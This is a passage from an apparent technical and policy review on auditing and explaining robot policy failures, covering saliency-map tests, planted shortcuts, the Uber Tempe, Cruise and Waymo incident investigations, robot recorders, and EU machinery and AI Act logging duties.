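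Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. When the ranking also took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the similarity disappeared almost immediately. Jain and colleagues' gradient audit of household robots does not make that distinction, so it may have the same problem, although it compared whole inputs rather than pixels.

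Later work has made the results for individual methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to the weights, but found that the result depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed. Researchers still use the randomisation test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to its own new maps. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong cause.

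Audits that replay the policy meet this requirement almost automatically. In a closed-loop test, a policy with random weights would almost never complete the task, whatever inputs it received, so every Shapley value would be close to zero.

### Explanations that interventions did not support

Even a saliency map that depends on the weights needs interpretation, and Atrey and colleagues showed that researchers often leave their interpretations untested. In papers on game-playing agents, they found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

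Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored them, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel.

In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, for example by fixing it or by resetting it to zero every few moments. The agent then played worse, to differing degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. So the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it did not show how the agent used it. In the third case, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more, but moving enemies closer made almost no difference.

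The Breakout result is weaker than it first appears, because Atrey and colleagues measured whether the highlighting followed the tunnel, not whether the agent still aimed at it. They showed that the saliency map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent may still have aimed at some of them. They advise using saliency maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

Robotics researchers have only partly taken this advice. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) compares a policy's attention maps with outlines that people drew around the relevant objects, and treats poor overlap as a sign of shortcut learning. Poor overlap is a reason for suspicion, but to test that suspicion, researchers would still have to erase the distracting object and see whether the arm moves differently. Information inside the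 network needs a similar test, since Jiang and colleagues found that policies that fetched the wrong object still encoded the requested one.

The result of an intervention can fit more than one explanation. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) moved a robot's scene camera so far that the object was sometimes out of view. When the robot succeeded anyway, the paper at first concluded that the robot had memorised the object's position. It withdrew the claim because the wrist camera was still working and could have guided the arm.

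### When methods disagree

Two methods can also give different answers about the same policy. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, provides an example in which both answers are correct. Malili trained simulated arms on human demonstrations after adding random errors to the recorded position of the object. The policies learned to rely less on that reading, because the person who moved the arm had steered it towards the object, and the arm's own position therefore also indicated where the object was. The policy's response to the reading, relative to a policy trained without errors, is

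α = V / (V + s²)

Here s² is the variance of the reading's error, and V is the variance of the policy's error in estimating the object's position from the arm's state. The more accurate that estimate is, the smaller V and α are.

For one type of policy trained with errors of about 12 millimetres, α was 0.25, so an auditor who shifted the reading and measured the next action would conclude that a wrong reading has little influence. Malili shifted the reading by 10 millimetres for a whole run. In all 15 policies that met the conditions for the test, the arm's aim moved by more than α implied, and in eight it followed the false reading fully. The arm's position had reflected what a person could see during training, but during the run the policy was moving the arm, so the arm's position reflected only where the policy had already been heading.

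Methods that appear to disagree may be measuring different things. One may measure an effect on the robot's next action and another the effect on the whole run, or one may measure what happens when a sensor is lost and another that sensor's average contribution. In a safety audit, the measurement closest to the harm should usually count for more, which favours closed-loop tests. But the auditor is still free to choose the method, and a manufacturer could run five methods and publish only the most flattering result without saying anything false.

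### Planted shortcuts and predictions made in advance

Researchers can test an audit on a policy whose weakness they already know. They plant a shortcut by pairing each task in the training data with an irrelevant cue, then swap the cues at test time. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted such a shortcut in π0 running on a physical robot. They recorded one instruction only from camera viewpoint A and another only from viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

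Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used the same design in simulation to test a way of detecting shortcuts without running the robot. They recorded the network's average internal state for each familiar pairing of task and viewpoint. They then gave it a swapped pairing and calculated

m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

In this formula, h is the network's state for the swapped pairing, c_task is its usual state for the instructed task, and c_cue is its usual state for the task that went with the viewpoint. A positive m means the network is closer to following the viewpoint than the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, m agreed closely with how often the robot took the shortcut (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings). This agreement supports an audit's finding much better than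 a plausible-looking map does, though the test covered only one kind of cue. Some models trained on the same recordings never took the shortcut, so the data alone did not determine the result.

A planted cue is usually stronger and simpler than shortcuts that arise by accident, so a method that finds the cue may still miss those shortcuts. Researchers should also audit a second policy trained without the planted cue, to see how often the method raises a false alarm.

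*PerturBot* (2026) checks for both kinds of error with paired edits. One edit changes the input but not the correct action, and the other changes the correct action by a known amount. The score is

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

where R is how much the policy moves when it shouldn't and S is the share of the required change that it makes. A policy that ignores the input has R = 0, but it also has S = 0, so it scores zero. The score needs no robot runs, which makes it quick to compute, but it has the same weakness as other open-loop tests.

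*NI-ACT* (2026) instead designs the training data to prevent the shortcut. Its robot takes directions from recorded brain signals, and each arrangement of three cubes appears three times in the data, with a different target each time. The scene alone therefore predicts the target only one time in three. To test whether the signal controls the arm, the researchers replace it with one recorded for another direction and keep everything else the same.

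Writing the prediction down before the test prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient method or interpretation afterwards. Malili did this for every test. The first prediction came from a standard statistical formula, which implied that certain policies would keep 86% of their normal response to the reading. They kept 23%. The formula with α, which came later, used a value of V measured at one noise level to predict the response at ten other settings. Its average error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard formula. Malili also predicted that two new sets of policies would succeed in 76.0% and 40.2% of attempts, and they succeeded in 75.8% and 37.5%. The amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so this result doesn't show that a low α caused the failures. All these tests took place in simulation with artificial errors.

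Before running their test of a policy's reasoning text, Trinh and colleagues wrote down how they would interpret every possible outcome, including no effect. They also downgraded a second comparison to a descriptive one, because ten tasks gave it only a 39% chance of detecting the effect they expected.

Physical trials need similar care, because lighting, wear and the person setting up the scene can all change during a day of testing. *CriticHack* (2026) compared policies trained with different reward models, but its design would also suit an input audit. The researchers chose the main statistic before the first trial. They ran 120 rounds on a real arm, each with one trial per condition in random order, so that gradual changes would affect all conditions alike. To place objects consistently, testers in *RoboChallenge* (2025) see a stored photograph laid over the live camera view and move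 the objects until the two match. The hospital's engineers could position a dummy in the doorway the same way.

### One collision and a general tendency

These tests mostly establish what a policy tends to do, which doesn't settle what happened in the one event the patient asked about. Panda and colleagues' driving audit gave stable averages for types of object but unstable rankings for individual objects.

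How much an audit can establish about one event depends partly on what the robot recorded. In the invented hospital replays, the robot stopped for the patient in 5% of runs, and in 80% once engineers had replaced her lidar returns with those of a solid figure. Out of 100 random draws of the policy's actions, 95 led to a collision with the original data. With the corrected data, 80 led to a stop, and at most five of those would have done so anyway. The correction therefore prevented between 75 and 80 of the 95 collisions:

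(0.80 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≤ P ≤ 0.80 / 0.95

The probability that better lidar returns would have prevented this collision is between 0.79 and 0.84, if the replays are realistic and there are enough of them.

If the robot had saved its random numbers, the engineers could get a better answer by repeating the same draw with the altered input and seeing whether the robot stopped. Malili, Jiang and colleagues, and Gerigk and colleagues all start the original and altered calculations from the same random numbers, so any difference in the action must come from the input. Doing the same would give the hospital a definite answer about the policy's next command, but once the robot slowed down or turned, the answer would again depend on how the simulator moved the patient.

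*Let It Be Simple* shows how much a complete record helps. The study took failed runs by a policy that had no readings of the arm's own state and restarted them from exact snapshots of the simulator. From just before the grasp, a policy with those readings completed 94.4% of the runs, while the original policy completed 5.6%. Everything up to the snapshot was identical, so the difference must come from the policies, not the situation. An audit can't make this comparison in a real setting such as a hospital corridor, because no exact snapshot of it exists.

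An audit of the single event may also explain very little. Suppose the robot had stopped in 97% of replays with the original data. The collision would then have been a rare chance outcome, and changing any one input would do little to explain it. The 3% failure rate would still matter to the hospital, because a robot that meets 200 such patients a week would fail to stop for about six of them.

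## What accident investigations show about each kind of explanation

Unlike replaying an invented collision, investigating real accidents provides some evidence about whether a hospital that knew which inputs had misled its robot would prevent the next accident. This is because investigators name causes at several levels and companies then change some of them. One of the fullest public records concerns an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the crash on which Macrae based his five sources of risk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

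### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own lidar, radar, cameras and driving software. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). The car's logs show how the software labelled her and what path it predicted she would take.

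| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
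| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the system reported no sensor faults, so an audit limited to sensor failures would have found nothing. The fault was in how the software processed the detections. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object as she walked steadily across the road. It assigned vehicles and bicycles a likely goal, usually following their lane, but assigned none to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

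Investigators could draw up this table because the car had a modular design. With an end-to-end policy, they might have had no labels or predicted paths to read.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Since hard braking couldn't, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

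It is tempting to blame the pause, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it would have achieved little on its own. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at v₀ = 19.3 metres per second. If braking builds up at a steady rate j, the speed after t seconds is

v(t) = v₀ − ½ j t²

until the braking reaches its limit. With j = 5, the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. Uber later raised the permitted build-up to 20, and with that setting the speed at impact would have been about 23. An engineer who found the pause and deleted that line of code would have corrected a real fault without doing much for this pedestrian.

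### The operator, the company and the state

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

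Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, and the federal regulator only invited them to submit safety assessments.

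| Layer | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The software discarded an object's history when its label changed | Uber kept the history and added crossing the road as a possible goal |
| Braking | The software paused, and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | Uber removed the pause and left Volvo's braking on |
| Operator | She was watching her phone | Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away |
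| Company | Nobody was solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing | Uber set up a safety department, and the NTSB told it to complete a safety management system |
| Government | Nobody reviewed test plans | The NTSB recommended compulsory assessments and expert review of applications |

The probable cause, in the NTSB's formal statement, was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Uber's procedures and "inadequate safety culture" came second, as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's own crossing and the state's weak oversight. Naming the operator first looks much like the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Yet none of the NTSB's six recommendations was about this operator or about the software's labels. Four went to federal and state authorities, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber's management. (Uber had already changed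 the software, which is presumably why the NTSB didn't ask it to.)

### Would the technical fix have been enough?

Better software would probably have prevented this crash. Uber reran the encounter in simulation with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repair on a case its engineers had studied closely, so the result is weak evidence about other cases. Volvo's standard braking system or an attentive operator would probably also have been enough. Volvo simulated its system in 20 variations of the woman's walk, and the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. That simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

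Three safeguards failed together, and restoring any one would probably have saved her life, so the facts of the crash don't single out one of them as the cause. Similarly, correcting either the camera or the lidar would have prevented most of the replayed hospital collisions. But the remedies differ in which future crashes they would prevent. Keeping an object's history helps when the system changes the object's label. A second employee or an independent braking system may also help with faults nobody has found yet. The NTSB relied on this argument when it wrote that a system still in development should be expected to fail, so the danger depends on the other layers of protection.

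The same report also supports a good reply from advocates of technical explanation. People are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often. Putting another person in the car therefore relies on monitoring that is known to be unreliable, whereas corrected software handles the same situation the same way every time. Volvo's braking system is the strongest case for both sides. It was a technical safeguard, and it was off because of an engineering problem that Uber and Volvo had solved by the time testing resumed nine months later, but explaining why nobody had solved it earlier requires looking at the company.

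### The Cruise dragging incident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies' boards and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

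Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after that type of collision, and it did. Cruise's technical remedy was to recall the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

That fix didn't keep Cruise's taxis in service, because California had already suspended the company's permits, partly over what it had told officials. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had played regulators a video of the crash, in some cases over a faulty connection, without mentioning the dragging. They had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. Managers were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first impact. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with the federal regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

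The company failed at communicative explanation in those meetings. The officials needed to know what the car had done after it stopped, and a company that thought about its listeners would have told them that first. The software finding was correct, but it couldn't explain why the company didn't tell them.

### School buses in Austin

No one was hurt in a more recent series of incidents. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing buses that had stopped to load or unload children. Waymo said that it had updated its software by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December, but the violations continued. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the cars had at least two dozen violations by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update.

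That is roughly 20 in the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the holidays. So the update may well have helped, as Waymo says, but it didn't eliminate the problem.

One incident after the update shows why software alone might not have been enough. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car with nobody inside that approached a bus on 12 January. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

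A technical explanation of that decision is that the car stopped, asked for help and acted on the answer. Better recognition of flashing lights might have made the question unnecessary, but the agent's "No" also needs explaining. The agent may have had a poor picture or been in a hurry. The prompt also combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and allowed only one answer. Engineers might also ask why a mistaken answer could override an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet stated a probable cause, but two days after the preliminary report came out, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

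Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the school district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. This remedy didn't depend on knowing what caused the violations. According to the district, Waymo refused. Its chief safety officer replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that he was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. His claim may be true, and it matters to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it doesn't explain the violations.

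In November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, but that period was much longer than the one before it, and the fleet size and the amount of scrutiny may also have changed. The total is withheld from the public filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on the website Bot Mutiny. The report also includes Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. Outsiders cannot tell how much the fix achieved without knowing how many buses the cars met in each period.

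### A flight recorder for robots

The inquiries into Uber, Cruise and Waymo relied on recordings. A hospital robot might have none, because few people have thought of it as a vehicle. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed a draft open standard for a recorder modelled on flight recorders. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

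The box stores one record about the robot and its maker, one about the contents of the box, and a long series of records of what the robot did. These can include motor commands and the positions the motors reached, readings from touch, infrared and motion sensors, sound clips, camera images, typed or transcribed commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision with a reason in words. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording can't change the robot's behaviour. (Winfield and colleagues concede that a robot which consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule.)

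The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, and camera images every 10 seconds or less often. Those rates are much too low for a collision. In the hospital case, the patient stepped out two and a half seconds before the impact, so the box would hold one or two records of the wheels from that time and have a one in four chance of holding a single camera image. In Tempe, the label changes all happened in less than six seconds, and a recorder that wrote every 2 seconds would have had an even chance of missing the one-second pause in braking.

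The inputs that an audit needs are fairly easy to store. The draft's example of a camera image is 307,200 characters, so 15 images a second would fill about 17 gigabytes an hour, and a cheap memory card could hold the last few hours.

A recorder's omissions matter as much as its speed. The draft makes every sensor, motor and decision field optional in the records of what the robot did, so a box that stored little more than the time would comply. It has no dedicated lidar field, though a manufacturer could put lidar data in one of the fields left free for its own use. The draft also doesn't call for the policy's weights or random numbers, which engineers need to replay a decision exactly. The field for a decision's reasons suits a rule-based robot, such as the draft's example of one that turns left because it detected an obstacle. A vision-language-action model could only fill that field with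 generated text, which may not reflect how it actually made the decision.

The box also does not record the pharmacy manager's request or the nurses' earlier near misses. That is a reasonable limit for a robot's recorder, but it means investigators have to ask staff about them.

### Staged accidents

Winfield's colleagues in a British project called RoboTIPS tested how recordings and interviews work together in accident investigations. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) had proposed that investigators find out what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat, and that they keep this search for lessons separate from any search for someone to punish. To try this approach, the project staged a series of accidents with volunteers playing the victims and witnesses. The investigators didn't know the script and worked as they would on a real case.

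*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated accidents. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms to help him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and carries on working alone. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. During this second accident, the project team secretly cut the power to the exoskeleton.

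Two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log, which held 12 measurements a second. They were confident about the second accident, and they were right about the power. From the interviews they learned that Paul had been upset, that his manager had advised him to stop and that no supervisor was present, none of which the sensors measured. The log showed every reading dropping to zero as Paul fell. His manager had suspected that Paul made a wrong movement because he was agitated, and without the log the investigators might not have ruled this out.

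Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. Later they recommend adding a regular signal to show that the robot is running, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The second statement is better. The zeros were convincing because witnesses confirmed them. Paul remembered that the robot had stopped responding, and the paramedic had found it too stiff to move.

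The investigators reached no firm conclusion about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the machine's arms at that moment, which suggested Paul hadn't pushed. But the data from his muscle sensors had been lost to a fault, and the recorder took only one reading a second, so a quick shove could have happened between readings.

The investigators made four recommendations. Two were operational: co-workers should keep a minimum distance, and an instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor should be binding. Nobody could have proposed these from the log alone. The other two were technical: the arms must not lock under load when the power fails, and an alarm should sound if the muscle sensors fail.

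This test covered only one accident, and the organisers knew its cause. Macrae himself led the investigation, so it isn't surprising that the inquiry considered the organisation as well as the machine. A fairer comparison would give one team only the log, another only the interviews and a third both, and score all three against the script.

The investigators later said they should have read the log first so they could ask better questions. They also thought this order was risky, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened. In the Tempe car's video, for example, the pedestrian emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, and anyone who watched it might conclude that no driver could have seen her. Four nights later, police put an officer in similar clothes at the roadside with a bicycle, and a colleague driving slowly towards her in the same car saw her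 from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The operator's account was no more reliable than the video. She said she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction, and her streaming records showed that the television programme had been playing.

### One control loop

Investigators need a way to connect logs with interviews. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which she explains in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). CAST treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard rather than as a chain of broken parts. The analyst draws the loops through which people and machines were supposed to keep the system safe, then checks each for missing or badly timed actions, missing feedback, or errors in the controller's process model, Leveson's term for how a person or machine represents the thing under control.

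Uber's supervision of its operators is a good worked example. The facts come from the NTSB's report, but the NTSB did not arrange them this way.

| Part of the loop | At Uber |
|---|---|
| Controller | The supervisors |
| Controlled process | The operator watching the road |
| Control actions | A ban on phones, training, and dismissal for serious breaches |
| Feedback | Recordings from the inward-facing camera, and reports from colleagues |
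| Process model | This operator follows the rules |

The analyst then checks the rest of the control loop. Control actions existed, since in about ten months to February 2018 Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Feedback existed too, but supervisors usually looked at a recording only after someone had reported a problem. Nobody had reported this operator, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had watched her recordings. When Uber removed the second employee from each car, it removed the colleague most likely to report her. So nothing corrected the supervisors' belief about her. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

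Stricter rules wouldn't have repaired this feedback loop, because the rule was already clear. Supervisors needed feedback without having to wait for a complaint. The camera that Uber installed after the crash provides it by sending the supervisor a report each time it chimes.

The same kind of diagram can include the driving software as a controller whose process model was its list of labels and predicted paths. That model was wrong because the software discarded the feedback about where the pedestrian had been. An analyst can therefore use CAST to combine the technical and organisational findings in one account, and can add the control loops above them, in which managers decided how many people to put in a car and Arizona decided what to require of managers. But CAST doesn't measure how much each flaw contributed, and it can't replace tests like Volvo's simulation.

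### Reading causes back from the outcome

All of these analysts knew that someone had died. Critics object that investigators start from a death and work backwards, so every unwatched recording looks like an ignored warning. Supervisors had also left recordings unwatched on thousands of nights when nobody died.

Psychologists have good evidence for this bias. Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), gave people accounts of historical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending judged that it had been more likely in advance than the others did. Knowing the ending also changed which earlier facts they considered relevant, a judgment that accident investigators have to make. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases, each written in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary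 or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

The finding of "inadequate safety culture" is among those the bias weakens most, because the NTSB did not compare Uber with a similar company that had avoided a fatal crash. The bias has much less effect on the finding that the software dropped an object's history, since anyone with the program and the data can check it. But that check doesn't support the claim that Uber should have noticed the flaw before the crash. Better evidence for that claim is that operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it.

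Investigators can also guard against the bias. When the NTSB considered when an attentive driver would have spotted the pedestrian, it counted from 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the road straightened. The radar had detected the pedestrian at 5.6 seconds, but the car was then coming out of a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. Investigators using CAST take a similar precaution by asking why each action made sense to the person at the time. The supervisors, for example, might have seen no reason to check on an operator with a clean record and an award.

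Incidents without injuries are also useful, because there is no terrible outcome to bias judgement. The school bus cases also allow an explanation to be tested against later events. The violations continued after the software update, but they should have stopped if the software had been the whole explanation.

Before blaming the manager who raised the robot's speed, a hospital could check whether the warning signs in the inquiry's report were visible before the collision. It could mix the ward's file up to the day before the collision with files from wards where robots had run without accidents, and ask safety officers from another hospital which wards they would have worried about. If they can't pick out the rehabilitation ward, the signs were probably visible only afterwards.

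## What laws and standards require an explanation to contain

Investigators can only use records that somebody kept and that they can obtain. In the hospital case, the patient, the safety officer and an independent engineer might all ask the manufacturer why the robot didn't stop. Several rules affect whether they get an answer and what it must contain, but legislators wrote them for different purposes and many don't apply yet. The European Union's rules are the most detailed, so the invented hospital in this example is in an EU country.

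### A standard with a separate scale for each audience

IEEE 7001-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which treats transparency as something a tester can measure. The draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The final standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

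The groups' needs differ enough that a robot could serve one well and another badly. The nurse is a user, and IEEE says users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. A button that makes the robot announce "I have stopped because someone is in front of me" might meet that need, if the announcement is true. The button would be almost useless to an investigator, who has to trace the internal process that led to an accident and would want time-stamped inputs, the commands sent to the wheels and the version of the policy. A single transparency score could hide this difference. The patient is a bystander, so the standard assesses what she can learn separately from what the nurse can learn.

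The standard doesn't entitle any group to an explanation. A hospital can create a duty to explain by writing a level for each group into its purchase contract. This is probably the quickest way, since the hospital doesn't have to wait for a law.

### What the Machinery Regulation makes a robot record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027, but dealers may keep selling robots that manufacturers placed on the market before then under the older rules. The regulation covers most robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals. It excludes road vehicles, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. It may therefore not cover a robot that tidies a kitchen.

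Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III requires two records. Control systems must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. Machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep the data for a year. Both records serve only to show that the machine complies if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives neither the patient nor the hospital a right to them.

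The one-year record may not cover the decision that matters in the hospital case. One reason is that most robots run a policy whose weights no longer change, so they may not count as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term depends on what a system can do and not only on when it learned, but a court could disagree.

The other doubt concerns the term "safety function", which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk. Suppose the learned policy steers the robot, and a separate scanner with no learned software cuts the motors when something comes within 30 centimetres. The manufacturer could argue that only the scanner performs a safety function. The robot might then have no record of why the policy kept commanding 0.8 metres per second.

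The regulation is stronger on changes to the machine. A robot must collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration, so it should have recorded the change when the technician raised the speed limit remotely. An investigator could learn when the limit changed, but not that the pharmacy manager had asked for faster service. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, development and testing behind it. An authority reading an accurate file might discover that all the training recordings came from service corridors. These two duties supply some material for a socio-technical explanation, but no one has to assemble it into an account of the accident.

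An authority can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if necessary to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and the weights of a VLA hardly fit that definition. But Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, also lets authorities require access to a product's embedded software.

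The only reference to "why" appears in a section on ergonomics. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". This is a duty of communicative explanation, but it covers planned actions rather than past ones, and the patient isn't an operator. The section also requires the reason to be comprehensible but doesn't require evidence that it is faithful. A VLA that generates fluent text before it moves might appear to comply even if the text has no effect on the movement.

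### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets broader duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires instructions that help deployers, the organisations that use a system, interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions must include information relevant to explaining that output. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

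These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

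Most robots will never come directly under these articles as products. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already listed road vehicles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section. Surgical robots are medical devices, which remain in Section A, so the full duties can still apply to them from August 2028.

For machinery, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. The amending article, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lists the provisions these requirements must reflect, including Articles 12, 13 and 19, and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. The manufacturer will therefore have to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 is not on the list, so nothing on the list obliges the hospital to keep the logs stored on its robot.

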